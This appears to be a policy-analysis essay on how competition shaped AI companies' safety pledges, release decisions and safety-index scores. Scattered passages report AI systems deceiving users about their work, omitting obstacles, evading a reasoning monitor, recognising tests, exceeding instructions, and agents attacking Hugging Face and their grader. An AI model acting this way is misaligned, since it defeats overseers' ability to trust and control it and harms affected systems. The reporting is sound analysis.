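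None of the press accounts of Bard, the new Bing or the first AI Overviews describes a death or serious injury. Bing's chatbot could produce threats but had no means of carrying them out, and few people are likely to follow AI Overviews' suggestion to put glue on pizza. But harm from bad advice is hard to trace. Someone who made a poor medical decision after reading a wrong answer might never connect the two, and no journalist would hear of it.

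Under the definition used here, a release can be unsafe even if no one is known to have been injured, because the definition depends on what the company knew or could have learned. Bard comes closest to an unsafe release, because Google's testers had seen it give answers that they thought could kill a diver. Whether it was unsafe depends on how many of those answers still got through the safeguards added before the launch, and on how likely anyone was to follow them. Google has not published the evaluation that its reviewers submitted.

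## How leading developers changed their pledges and releases under competition

Google and Microsoft differ in much more than their share of the search market, so comparing them can't show how much market position mattered. Following one company over several years removes some of these differences, because its founders and much of its culture stay the same while its competitors change. OpenAI and Anthropic are the most useful companies to follow. Neither had an older business to protect, so "position" here means how far ahead a company was in capability and how closely its rivals followed. The models also changed over time, so a company that becomes more cautious may be reacting to a more dangerous model instead of to its competitors.

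### Shorter tests at OpenAI

OpenAI announced its model GPT-4o on May 13, 2024, the day before Google's annual conference. In July, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into one week and had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. "We basically failed at the process," one person told the newspaper. OpenAI said it had not cut corners, though it acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT, later alleged in a lawsuit that Sam Altman had brought the launch forward to beat Google. OpenAI denied responsibility for the death.

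In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that testers had only days to examine OpenAI's newest models, compared with six months for GPT-4. OpenAI tested GPT-4 in late 2022 and early 2023, when no rival sold anything comparable. One GPT-4 tester told the newspaper that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months.

If testers took two months on average to find a dangerous capability, and were equally likely to find it on any day, they would find it about 95% of the time in six months of testing and about 11% of the time in one week. Short tests also give a firm less reason to wait for the results, as in Choi and colleagues' model.

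OpenAI gave a different reason for testing faster. Its safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), says the company can now improve its models more often and so needs automated tests that can keep up, along with occasional deeper studies. Automated tests can check more in a day than people can, but they are less useful for dangers that nobody has thought of. The GPT-4 tester's account suggests that some of these take time to notice.

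On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and the new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI later said that some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but that it went ahead because its automated tests and trials with users had looked good. OpenAI had no test for flattery. The New York Times later reported that users in the trials had been more likely to come back to this version. A company competing for daily users has reason to value that, though no particular launch by a rival explains OpenAI's decision to release the update.

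Competition had a clearer influence at the end of that year. Google released Gemini 3 on November 18, and about two weeks later Altman declared the "code red" described earlier. OpenAI postponed work on advertising and other products to improve ChatGPT, and released GPT-5.2 on December 11. The Wall Street Journal reported that some employees had wanted to delay the model to improve it, and that Altman told staff to make more use of user signals in training, a method that had contributed to the flattery in April. This is evidence of haste but not of an unsafe release, because employees can want to improve a model without knowing that it is dangerous.

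### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared, but used it for safety research instead of releasing it. In March 2023, the company said it had held Claude back because it did not want to speed up AI progress, and was now releasing it because the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed.

The release condition would not have predicted this, because Anthropic was a small entrant with no famous brand or older profits, so it had little to lose from a failure and a new market to win. The most likely explanation is that its founders, who had left OpenAI partly over safety, counted some of the harm to other people as their own loss. Waiting may have cost Anthropic a lot of revenue. In 2026 Claude still had a much smaller share of the market for AI assistants than ChatGPT. However, Anthropic has concentrated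 on selling to businesses, and an earlier launch might not have been as popular as ChatGPT.

Anthropic, like Google, released its model because ChatGPT had launched, even though Anthropic had no search business to defend. Anthropic's explanation is equally consistent with fear of being left behind and with concern for the public, since a release does less to speed up a race that has already begun.

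In September 2023, Anthropic adopted its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which set out levels of capability and the safeguards each level required. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. PC Gamer quotes the original wording, which included a duty to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

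Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped this commitment. Anthropic attributed the change to "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. Semafor reported that one of the company's executives told Time it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Less than two weeks before the change, investors had valued Anthropic at $380 billion. It had far more reputation and money to lose than in 2023, which in the release condition should have made it more careful. But it also had stronger competitors and more to gain from keeping up with them.

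Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also added requirements for a published safety roadmap, regular risk reports and outside reviews. In April, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of its directors, the power to ask for such reviews and approve the reviewers. These measures help the public see what risks the company takes but don't oblige it to stop.

A promise to pause doesn't constrain a company while its models are too weak to trigger a pause. Anthropic dropped its promise just as its models were becoming capable enough that it might have to pause. If other companies behave the same way, pledges made early in a race are poor evidence of what a company will do later.

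### What the policies allow if a rival is careless

Several developers reserved the right to lower their safeguards in response to a careless competitor. Anthropic did so in a footnote in October 2024, while its commitment to pause was still in force. It wrote that "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection, reasoning that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. It also promised to acknowledge the danger publicly and to press the American government to act.

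OpenAI followed in April 2025, writing that "we may adjust our requirements" if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It set itself four conditions: it would first confirm that the risks had changed, then announce the adjustment, judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause soon drew criticism.

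Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, set a broader and less specific condition than OpenAI. Its February 2025 framework said that some precautions do little for society unless every developer takes them, and that Google's own adoption of them "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". A rival could therefore trigger the condition without releasing anything dangerous. Meta's framework, published the same month, had a similar effect, although it did not mention careless rivals. Meta promised to stop developing any model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe and whose risk it could not reduce. Once another company's model can do the same damage, it becomes harder to argue that Meta's model uniquely enables it.

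Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy has an appendix on commitments related to competitors, which Anthropic kept in the July 2026 version. According to Time, the company promised in version 3.0 to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts, and to delay development if its leaders thought both that Anthropic was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. There is a good argument for the condition that Anthropic be leading, because a follower's pause does little about a danger that comes from the leader's system, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model. But the leading company can change within weeks, and Anthropic itself decides whether it is ahead.

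These clauses are based on the partly true idea that strict safeguards are pointless if a criminal can use another company's model. If two models are equally capable, a careless rival's safeguards stop 50% of misuse attempts, OpenAI's stop 95%, and the two sets fail independently, a criminal who tries both models succeeds 52.5% of the time. If OpenAI lowers its own figure to 60%, it is still more protective than its rival, but the criminal now succeeds 70% of the time. The overall risk stays the same only if every request that gets past OpenAI's safeguards would also have got past the rival's. The risk would rise further if OpenAI's model were the more capable one, so a leader has a weaker case for using such a clause than a follower does.

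If two companies both made OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than a rival, the promise would keep them from repeatedly undercutting each other, but a single careless developer could still lower the standard for everyone. That developer could well be an entrant with little to lose. Even if few people used the entrant's model, its release would give much larger companies a reason to relax their rules.

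Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that a panel found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause. The panel was convened by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against catastrophic AI risks, and several of its members had already warned publicly about these risks. Still, two of the four companies have enormous profits from older businesses and two have none, so such profits did not prevent the retreat.

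### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

A developer can weaken its safety pledges and still restrict a release. Six or seven weeks after dropping its commitment to pause, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not make it generally available. The company said the model was much better at hacking than earlier ones. Through Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations early access so they could find and fix flaws in their own software. On June 9 it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone, with safeguards that pass some requests to a weaker model.

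Epoch AI (2026), a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but was less sure that Mythos was much better at finding them. If competitors were improving at the trend rate, Anthropic could wait two months and still be ahead. OpenAI had released GPT-5.4 in March, but with a lead of this size, only Anthropic could offer customers the best hacking model.

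Unlike a firm that merely protects its existing sales, Anthropic used the delay to reduce the danger, because criminals could no longer exploit the flaws that the selected organisations repaired. The delay also cost it less than a complete halt would have. It kept selling its older models, and the restricted release introduced the new one to some important customers and attracted publicity. Large models are also expensive to run, so a limited launch would have suited a company that was short of computing power. None of this shows that Anthropic exaggerated the danger, but it does make the episode weak evidence about what the company would do if waiting were expensive.

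### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had a smaller lead, if any, when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra that September, a model it had planned to release in October. Google was catching up with Gemini 4 Argon. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra on September 3 and two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, later that month, a pace that Gangwar (2026) called "breakneck" in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*.

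On September 28 OpenAI announced that it would not release a new model because of safety concerns. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told The Wall Street Journal that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Zeff 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*). The model was better than its predecessor at finishing difficult tasks without help, but Jain said it was also more deceptive and did not always tell users truthfully what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

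A release at that time was unusually risky for OpenAI. The company had recently disclosed that some of its AI agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by visiting government websites without authorisation. It had also paused training of its most advanced models the week before (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). On the day after the announcement, Altman was due to address software developers and OpenAI's president was due at a White House meeting on AI. OpenAI might have lost far more customers and political goodwill than usual if a new failure had occurred then. Both *p* and *R* were high in the release condition.

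The gain from release may also have been small. GPT-6 Astra was less than four weeks old, and most people who would have paid for its successor were probably already paying for Astra. This is the replacement effect, here in a company with no older business. A developer that releases a model every few weeks gives up little by skipping one. Suppose GPT-6 Astra would earn 100 until the next major model was ready, and the new version would have raised this to 105. *G* would be 5, and with possible losses of 380, the company would accept a risk of at most 5/385, or about 1.3%.

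By mid-November, OpenAI was already selling GPT-6.1 Sol, a smaller model from the same generation, which it then replaced. On November 17 it launched GPT-6.2 Astra, priced 20% below GPT-6 Astra. The new model scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026).

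*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's own safety results for GPT-6.2 Astra. The model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether a model does what people want, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. It was also better in some tests at evading a monitor that reads its reasoning, and it showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI is losing ground on safety, because good scores are less reassuring when a model can recognise tests.

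Leaving out obstacles resembles the dishonesty that led OpenAI to reject GPT-6.1 Astra. The fault may have been much milder in the new model, or the company may have become less willing to wait after skipping one release. OpenAI has not published enough about the cancelled model for outsiders to tell which. Andrea Baronchelli, a researcher at City St George's, University of London, said at the time that the published information did not show how likely the model was to cause harm (Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*). Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the decision but wanted independent oversight, so that such choices would not depend on a company's voluntary process.

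| Case | Position at the time | What rivals had recently released | What waiting cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, 2022 | Ahead of public chatbots | Nothing comparable before ChatGPT | Perhaps first place in a new market |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | About seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws | GPT-5.4 | About two months of general sales |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Near the front, with Google catching up | Gemini 4 Argon | Up to seven weeks without a new top model |

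Only the first of these companies was a small start-up, and it may have lost the most. In the other two cases, a large company gave up a few weeks or months of sales of one model while still selling others.

A company can also endanger the public by using a dangerous model that it refuses to release. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than those they sell. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and Mills reported that an unreleased model was responsible for an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

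### The calls to slow down

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave two reasons for a public appeal on September 12, 2026. One was that AI had begun to speed up its own development. The other was the attack on Hugging Face, in which a large group of OpenAI's agents went after targets unrelated to their task and tried to break into the system that was grading them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) warned that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

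Amodei proposed three steps to slow the improvement of AI capabilities without halting it. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the same ongoing access as its employees, so they could check whether it kept its promises. Anthropic immediately committed to this step. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with help from their governments where the law was an obstacle. Third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei thought that even an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the risk. He said he had not supported a pause in 2023 because he thought models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from the extra time.

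Altman backed a voluntary slowdown, and more than 1,000 AI workers petitioned the US government, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026). A few days before the appeal, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". In November, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed industry-wide limits on AI development.

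Some experts wanted governments to lead instead. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield told the Science Media Centre that "the more AI companies talk about slowing down, the less change we see" and called for enforceable rules.

### Whose profits a slowdown would protect

The executives who called for a slowdown ran the two companies with the most to lose from being overtaken. In *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Stokel-Walker (2026) pointed out that large American developers were warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese open-weight models were eroding their commercial advantage. Barez worried that companies might capture regulation for their own benefit. Mistral, a French developer of open-weight models, told Axios that letting "a handful of companies" decide in private what is safe for everyone was also a risk.

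Whether a slowdown would protect the leaders depends on what it limits. Suppose the leader's capability is 120 on some scale and the follower's is 100. If a rule limits both to improving by at most 10% a year, after one year the leader will be at 132 at most and the follower at 110, so the leader can keep its 20% advantage. Both also save money they would have spent trying to outpace each other. If the rule instead caps capability at 120, a follower that improves by 20% a year catches up within a year. Amodei's second step includes limits on the rate of progress, and he wrote that coordination would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A critic could read this as a promise to keep the current leaders ahead.

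Outside evaluators would also burden small companies more. If a team cost $20 million a year, that would be 0.03% of Anthropic's $65 billion revenue, but 20% of revenue for a company with $100 million. However, Amodei addressed his proposal to frontier AI companies, so most start-ups would probably not have to comply.

There are good replies to the charge of self-interest. A slowdown among American companies alone would help the Chinese developers who threaten their profits, unless governments also kept Chinese models out of the market. Amodei made his appeal about two months before Anthropic's shares went on sale, when a chief executive usually has reason to promise investors rapid growth. Coxon, who gave up a job in the industry over the same dangers, stood to gain nothing from protecting its profits. A proposal can also be good for the public even if its proposers would profit from it.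 The US government could accept a slowdown and design the rules so that they didn't lock in the companies' current ranking.

Cases where safety and profit conflict would give better evidence about motive. A company that cares mainly about safety should hold back even when it is behind or when pausing would mean losing its lead. It should also support limits that let followers catch up, apply the same caution to models it uses only internally, and let evaluators publish findings that embarrass it. If it cares mainly about profit, it would support a slowdown only when it is ahead.

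The record so far is mixed. In February, competition led Anthropic to drop its promise to pause. In September, when it was at or near the front, it proposed a collective slowdown. A company might well do both to protect its lead, or because it sincerely believes a pause is useless unless others join. Anthropic told Axios that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security, and that it might hold back "even when it costs us". The delay is some evidence of sincerity, but how much Anthropic lost by it is unknown. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra when it had no clear lead, which counts in its favour, although it may have lost little by doing so. Many employees of both companies remain unconvinced, and several who spoke to Mills feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

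### Trusting oneself more than one's rivals

A company can also make a race more dangerous without caring about profit. On December 1, 2026, Shaya Zarkesh, who had led Anthropic's internal research infrastructure team, published an open letter to his former colleagues, which Faisal (2026) summarises in *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Says the Lab's 'Only We Can Do AI Safely' Stance*. Zarkesh wrote that because Anthropic believes only it will take the right precautions, its staff see "a strong altruistic case for keeping Anthropic ahead". He argued that this makes it easier for them to justify compromises on safety as a way to keep a less careful company from winning.

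Here someone inside a company observes the "saviour premium" from the models of racing. As in those models, the premium shrinks when a firm thinks more highly of its rivals. Zarkesh writes that the more charitable Anthropic becomes towards its competitors, "the harder it becomes to justify its own acceleration on safety grounds".

Zarkesh also says that Anthropic first questioned whether to do capabilities research at all, then decided to stay near the frontier without advancing it, and finally became comfortable with models that help build their successors. The public record broadly supports this account. In 2023 the company said it had held Claude back to avoid speeding up progress, and by late 2026 it had the highest-ranked model in the world. But Zarkesh is one former employee making a case, and he credits Anthropic with real safety measures, such as bringing in outside evaluators. Anthropic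 declined to comment on the letter.

Amodei's essay is partial evidence against the charge. He wrote that it would be a mistake to treat the Hugging Face attack as one company's failure, that similar but less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic, and that every leading developer should act as if the attack had been its own. A company that believed only its rivals were dangerous would have little reason to say this. But he also said Anthropic aims to show that a company can build AI carefully and succeed commercially, which requires it to keep its models close to the most capable available.

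Staying ahead may still be the right choice if Anthropic is much safer than its competitors, because customers who use its models are not using more dangerous ones. But several companies can believe this about themselves, and at most one can be the safest. Each knows its own precautions in detail and sees mostly the failures of the others, so all of them are likely to overestimate how much safer they are.

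Zarkesh wants Amodei and Altman to speak to each other directly. In November, OpenAI published closely guarded data on its models' training without any assurance that its competitors would do the same, and Zarkesh praised it for this. More information of this kind could give each company a more accurate idea of how careful the others are. If they were more careful than it had assumed, it would have less reason to believe that it must win, though the commercial reasons to hurry would remain.

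## How the safety practices of leaders and followers compare

OpenAI and Anthropic have spent most of their history near the front of the race, so they are little help in judging companies that trail. A comparison of many companies at one time includes followers, but the companies also differ in age, wealth, nationality and their founders' aims.

### The AI Safety Index

The broadest comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, plans for controlling AI that surpasses humans, governance, and openness. The institute's staff collected evidence up to June 3, 2026, mostly from public documents, and sent a survey to all nine companies, five of which answered. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew best and decided how much weight to give each indicator.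 A company's score is the average of its six area grades, on a scale from 0 (an F) to 4.3 (an A+).

| Firm | Safety score | Change since December 2025 | AI capability, late 2026 | Founded | Profits in an older business |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | −0.01 | First | 2021 | No |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | −0.03 | Second | 2015 | No |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | −0.07 | Third | 1998 (Google) | Yes |
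| Meta | 1.32 | +0.22 | Follower | 2004 | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | −0.24 | Follower | 2019 | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | −0.11 | Follower | 1999 (Alibaba) | Yes |
| xAI | 0.65 | −0.52 | Near the front in August, behind it by late October | 2023 | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | −0.55 | Follower | 2023 | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | New | Follower | 2023 | No |

The last three firms received failing grades, and even Anthropic received only a C+. The average gap between the top three companies and the other five that appeared in both editions grew from about 1.3 points to 1.5.

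Some of that growth may come from changes in method. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), the previous edition, used 35 indicators and a slightly different panel. The latest edition added two indicators, on military work and serious incidents, and xAI had just had a very serious incident. xAI also did not answer the survey, for the first time since the first edition, so reviewers had less evidence in its favour.

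### Which kind of market position fits the scores

The next table divides the nine companies in several ways and compares the average scores.

| First group | Its average | Average of the rest | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability leaders in November (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google) | 2.32 | 0.75 | 1.56 |
| Capability leaders in August (Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI) | 1.86 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Founded before 2023 | 1.67 | 0.48 | 1.19 |
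| Larger firms (all but Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral) | 1.63 | 0.56 | 1.07 |
| Profits in an older business (Google, Meta, Alibaba) | 1.40 | 1.21 | 0.19 |

Safety scores differ least when firms are grouped by older profits. They differ most when firms are grouped by capability in November's ranking, but the reviewers' evidence was five months old by then. With August's ranking, the difference falls by almost half because xAI replaces Google among the leaders. High safety scores are therefore associated more with a long record near the front in capability than with a brief period there.

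The companies' founding years also fit their scores well. All three companies with failing scores started in 2023, after ChatGPT had shown how large the market was, and had to catch up with established rivals from the beginning. But Anthropic, which has the highest score, is only two years older.

Anthropic and xAI are both young companies with no older business to protect. Their founders' stated motives were also similar, since both groups presented their company as a correction to the failings of existing developers. Yet their scores differ by two points on a 4.3-point scale. Because both are entrants, that status cannot explain the difference, which probably has more to do with what the people running each company wanted.

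With only nine companies, a single company can change the result. Without Anthropic, the difference for older profits rises from 0.19 to 0.48, and incumbents look noticeably more careful than entrants.

### Safety reports and tests of the models

A company's pre-release tests bear more directly on its release decisions than its policies do. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish substantial results from tests for dangerous capabilities. Reviewers found "gaping holes" in xAI's tests and almost nothing to assess from the Chinese companies or Mistral. No company had run a trial with human volunteers to measure how much its flagship model would help someone cause serious harm.

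Companies can also publish safety reports late. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its safety report about three weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 that July and published its report in August. In both cases, customers were using the model before outsiders could check what the company had tested.

The followers do better on some tests of the models themselves. On HELM Safety, a set of five tests from Stanford University, Alibaba's model scored 0.98 out of 1, OpenAI's 0.97 and Anthropic's 0.96. Z.ai had the highest score on another benchmark, which measures how many of 5,694 improper requests a model refuses.

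The leaders' models are better, however, at resisting determined attackers, who do more than simply ask. One test in the index measures how well AI agents withstand manipulation, with lower scores being better. OpenAI's models scored 41.5, Anthropic's 44.5, Google's 68 and Z.ai's 75.8, while those from xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral all scored about 90.

In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research non-profit FAR.AI estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a reliable way past a model's safeguards against chemical, biological and cyber attacks. The estimates were more than $14,000 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but under $300 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. On this measure, Google, one of the richest incumbents, did little better than xAI, a late entrant.

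Google's model was older than the two that held out, but newer models show a similar gap. In the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, attempts to get help with chemical weapons succeeded 5.7% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in the same week of November. In a public competition that month, one of Nvidia's models was the easiest of 24 to break. Nvidia is an entrant in AI models but earns enormous profits from chips, so having money does not ensure that a company builds strong safeguards.

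### Grok, a late entrant

xAI launched its chatbot, Grok, in 2023, according to a complaint by the City of Baltimore (2026). By then ChatGPT had a large audience, and xAI offered fewer restrictions as a reason to switch. It promised that Grok would answer "spicy questions that are rejected by most other AI systems". This is the opposite of Anthropic's attempt to sell safety. Customers who chose Grok for its lack of restrictions are less likely to leave when it offends people, so *R*, the future profit that xAI would lose after a failure, may be small.

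On July 8, 2025, Grok praised Hitler in posts on X, the social network xAI owned, and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI had recently instructed the model not to avoid politically incorrect claims. The company deleted posts, apologised and blamed a faulty update. It released Grok 4 on July 9. The scandal evidently did not deter the US Defense Department, which announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million within a week of the posts.

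In December 2025 xAI gave all users tools to generate and edit images, according to OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026). People used them to undress women and children in photographs. The Future of Life Institute cites researchers' estimate that xAI's chatbot, Grok, made about 3 million sexualised images in less than two weeks, including about 23,000 of children. Malaysia and Indonesia temporarily banned Grok. xAI first restricted the tools to paying users, then announced that it had stopped Grok's account on X from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes. Investigators found that the separate Grok app still did this.

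Whether this was an unsafe release depends on what xAI could have learned beforehand. The Pennsylvania Attorney General called the misuse "all too predictable". Virginia, which sued Elon Musk's companies in November 2026, argues that most major developers had designed their products to prevent it. If they are right, a few hours of testing would have revealed the danger. The company replied that it had acted promptly when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*). It has also sued one of the users (Moon, 2026, *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*).

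Virginia alleges that xAI removed standard safeguards to promote a "lagging product", which is how a follower with little to lose would behave. PhillyVoice reported that the image tools brought a surge in engagement with Grok on X, so xAI did gain from releasing them. But Virginia is suing xAI and has reason to describe its motives harshly, and Musk has long objected to restrictions on chatbots. xAI also sued to overturn a Minnesota law against AI tools that create nude images of real people, according to News From The States. That law would bind xAI's competitors too, so fear of falling behind does not fully explain why xAI sued.

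The possible penalties are modest for a company of this size. Virginia is seeking $2,500 for each wilful violation. If a court found 23,000 violations, the company would owe $57.5 million, less than 1% of SpaceX's AI revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Lawsuits by other states and by victims could add much more.

### Meta's chatbots and minors

Meta is rich and famous but trails in AI capability. It is the incumbent in social networks, where it offers AI characters. In August 2025 Reuters reported that Meta's internal rules allowed these chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passage after Reuters asked about it. Employees had written and approved the permission, so inadequate testing cannot explain this failure.

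According to court filings unsealed in January 2026, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, personally approved minors' access to romantic chatbots despite repeated warnings from staff. Meta said that New Mexico, which had sued it, was quoting the company's documents selectively.

Meta may have behaved like a threatened incumbent, even though its wealth and brand gave it reason to be careful. The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that Zuckerberg pressed employees to loosen the chatbots' restrictions, saying he had missed out on Snapchat and TikTok and would not miss out on this. Meta denied that he had resisted adding safeguards. If the report is right, Meta's success in an older market made it more afraid of losing the next one. Google was under similar pressure when it launched Bard, yet kept its strictest standard for child safety, so a threat to an incumbent's business does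 not fully determine which risks it takes.

People whose friends all use Instagram cannot easily leave it, which limits Meta's *R*. In 2026 a New Mexico jury found that Meta had misled consumers about the safety of its platforms and endangered children. It ordered the company to pay $5,000 per violation, a total of $375 million, or about 0.6% of Meta's 2024 profit of $62 billion. This penalty doesn't measure what the chatbots cost Meta, because the case was about its platforms in general and Meta had tried to keep any mention of chatbots out of the trial.

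### Why followers give their models away

DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral release their best models with open weights, while Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not. Some followers also keep their best models closed. Alibaba and xAI publish the weights of only their weaker or older models, and Meta, which used to publish the weights of its best models, has kept those of its newer Muse Spark private.

A follower gives up less than a leader by publishing its model's weights. Suppose a leader could earn 100 by selling access to its model and a follower could earn 10. Publishing the weights would end those sales but bring either company 20 from related services, publicity and outside programmers' improvements. The leader would lose 80, and the follower would gain 10.

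Open release also helps a follower reach customers who would not send their data to a small or foreign company, because these customers can run the model on their own computers. The follower therefore needs fewer chips. Free models push down the leader's prices, leaving it less money to extend its lead. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that, according to researchers, China's use of open-weight models is narrowing the gap with the United States.

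But anyone can remove an open-weight model's safeguards by training it further. The Future of Life Institute found no protection against this in DeepSeek's, Z.ai's or Mistral's models. Z.ai's high score for refusing improper requests therefore applies only to the model as Z.ai released it. Whitehead (2026) reports in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* that open-weight models also performed worst as autonomous agents on an independent safety tracker.

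Publishing a model's weights can also make the damage last longer, because nobody can recall the downloaded copies. Suppose an unsafe model does 80 units of harm every month, and its developer has assets worth 10 units. If the developer runs the model on its own computers and shuts it down after a month, the victims lose 80 and recover 10. If it publishes the weights and people use them for two years, the victims lose 1,920, which is 24 times as much, and still recover only 10.

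Supporters of open-weight models reply that outside researchers can study them, that users can keep their data private, and that the models are usually less capable than the best closed ones. The last point is becoming less reassuring. F5 Labs (2026), part of a security company, placed Z.ai's GLM-5.2 within a few points of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in capability. But it gave GLM-5.2 a security score of only 47, compared with 93 for another Anthropic model, Claude Sonnet 5.

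### Why the comparison may mislead

Most of the index measures what companies write down and disclose. In the area covering model behaviour and actual incidents, Z.ai and Alibaba received a C−, just below the C of OpenAI and Google, while Meta received a D−. A company with excellent documents can still cause harm. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face after the index's cut-off date, and that Anthropic's agents also hacked into companies.

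National differences also affect the scores. Chinese law requires security assessments before public release and allows fines of up to 5% of a company's turnover, so Chinese developers have less need to publish voluntary promises. The institute gave its reviewers a summary of Chinese law to help them allow for this, but they still had to judge companies partly by documents customary in America. However, China has no binding national rules on catastrophic AI risks, so some of the gap between Chinese and American scores probably reflects a real difference in safety practices.

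The reviewers could choose their own weights, so small differences in score, such as the 0.01 between Z.ai and Alibaba, are meaningless. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot see how far the reviewers disagreed. Its indicators also favour companies that discuss catastrophic risks. Mistral would probably do better on an index that ignored these risks, which its leaders play down.

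Counting incidents has the opposite bias because a popular product, such as Google's AI Overviews, can cause more of them even if it fails less often. OpenAI faces lawsuits over several deaths, and in October 2026 eight states sued it over harm to minors (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). These lawsuits may reflect ChatGPT's huge audience as much as OpenAI's carelessness. Incident counts can also make more open companies look less safe. Anthropic itself disclosed that hackers had used Claude in an espionage campaign, which a more secretive company might not have done.

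### Whether leading makes a company safer

Even if leaders are safer, their lead may be the cause, because revenue from a popular model can pay for safety researchers, outside testers and stronger safeguards. A struggling follower may want these just as much but be unable to afford them. Another theory is that followers knowingly take more risk to catch up. The two explanations call for different remedies, since cheap shared tests would help a company that lacks money but do little for one determined to launch first.

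Money can explain at most part of the gap between leaders and followers. Anthropic adopted its safety framework in 2023, when it was still small, while Meta and Alibaba could easily afford more safety staff than they have. Good researchers may improve both capability and safety, and many of them choose employers that take safety seriously. Safety may also help a company lead if cautious businesses prefer its models. Leaders also need stronger safeguards because their models can do more damage, so a follower's lower score does not always mean its releases are more dangerous.

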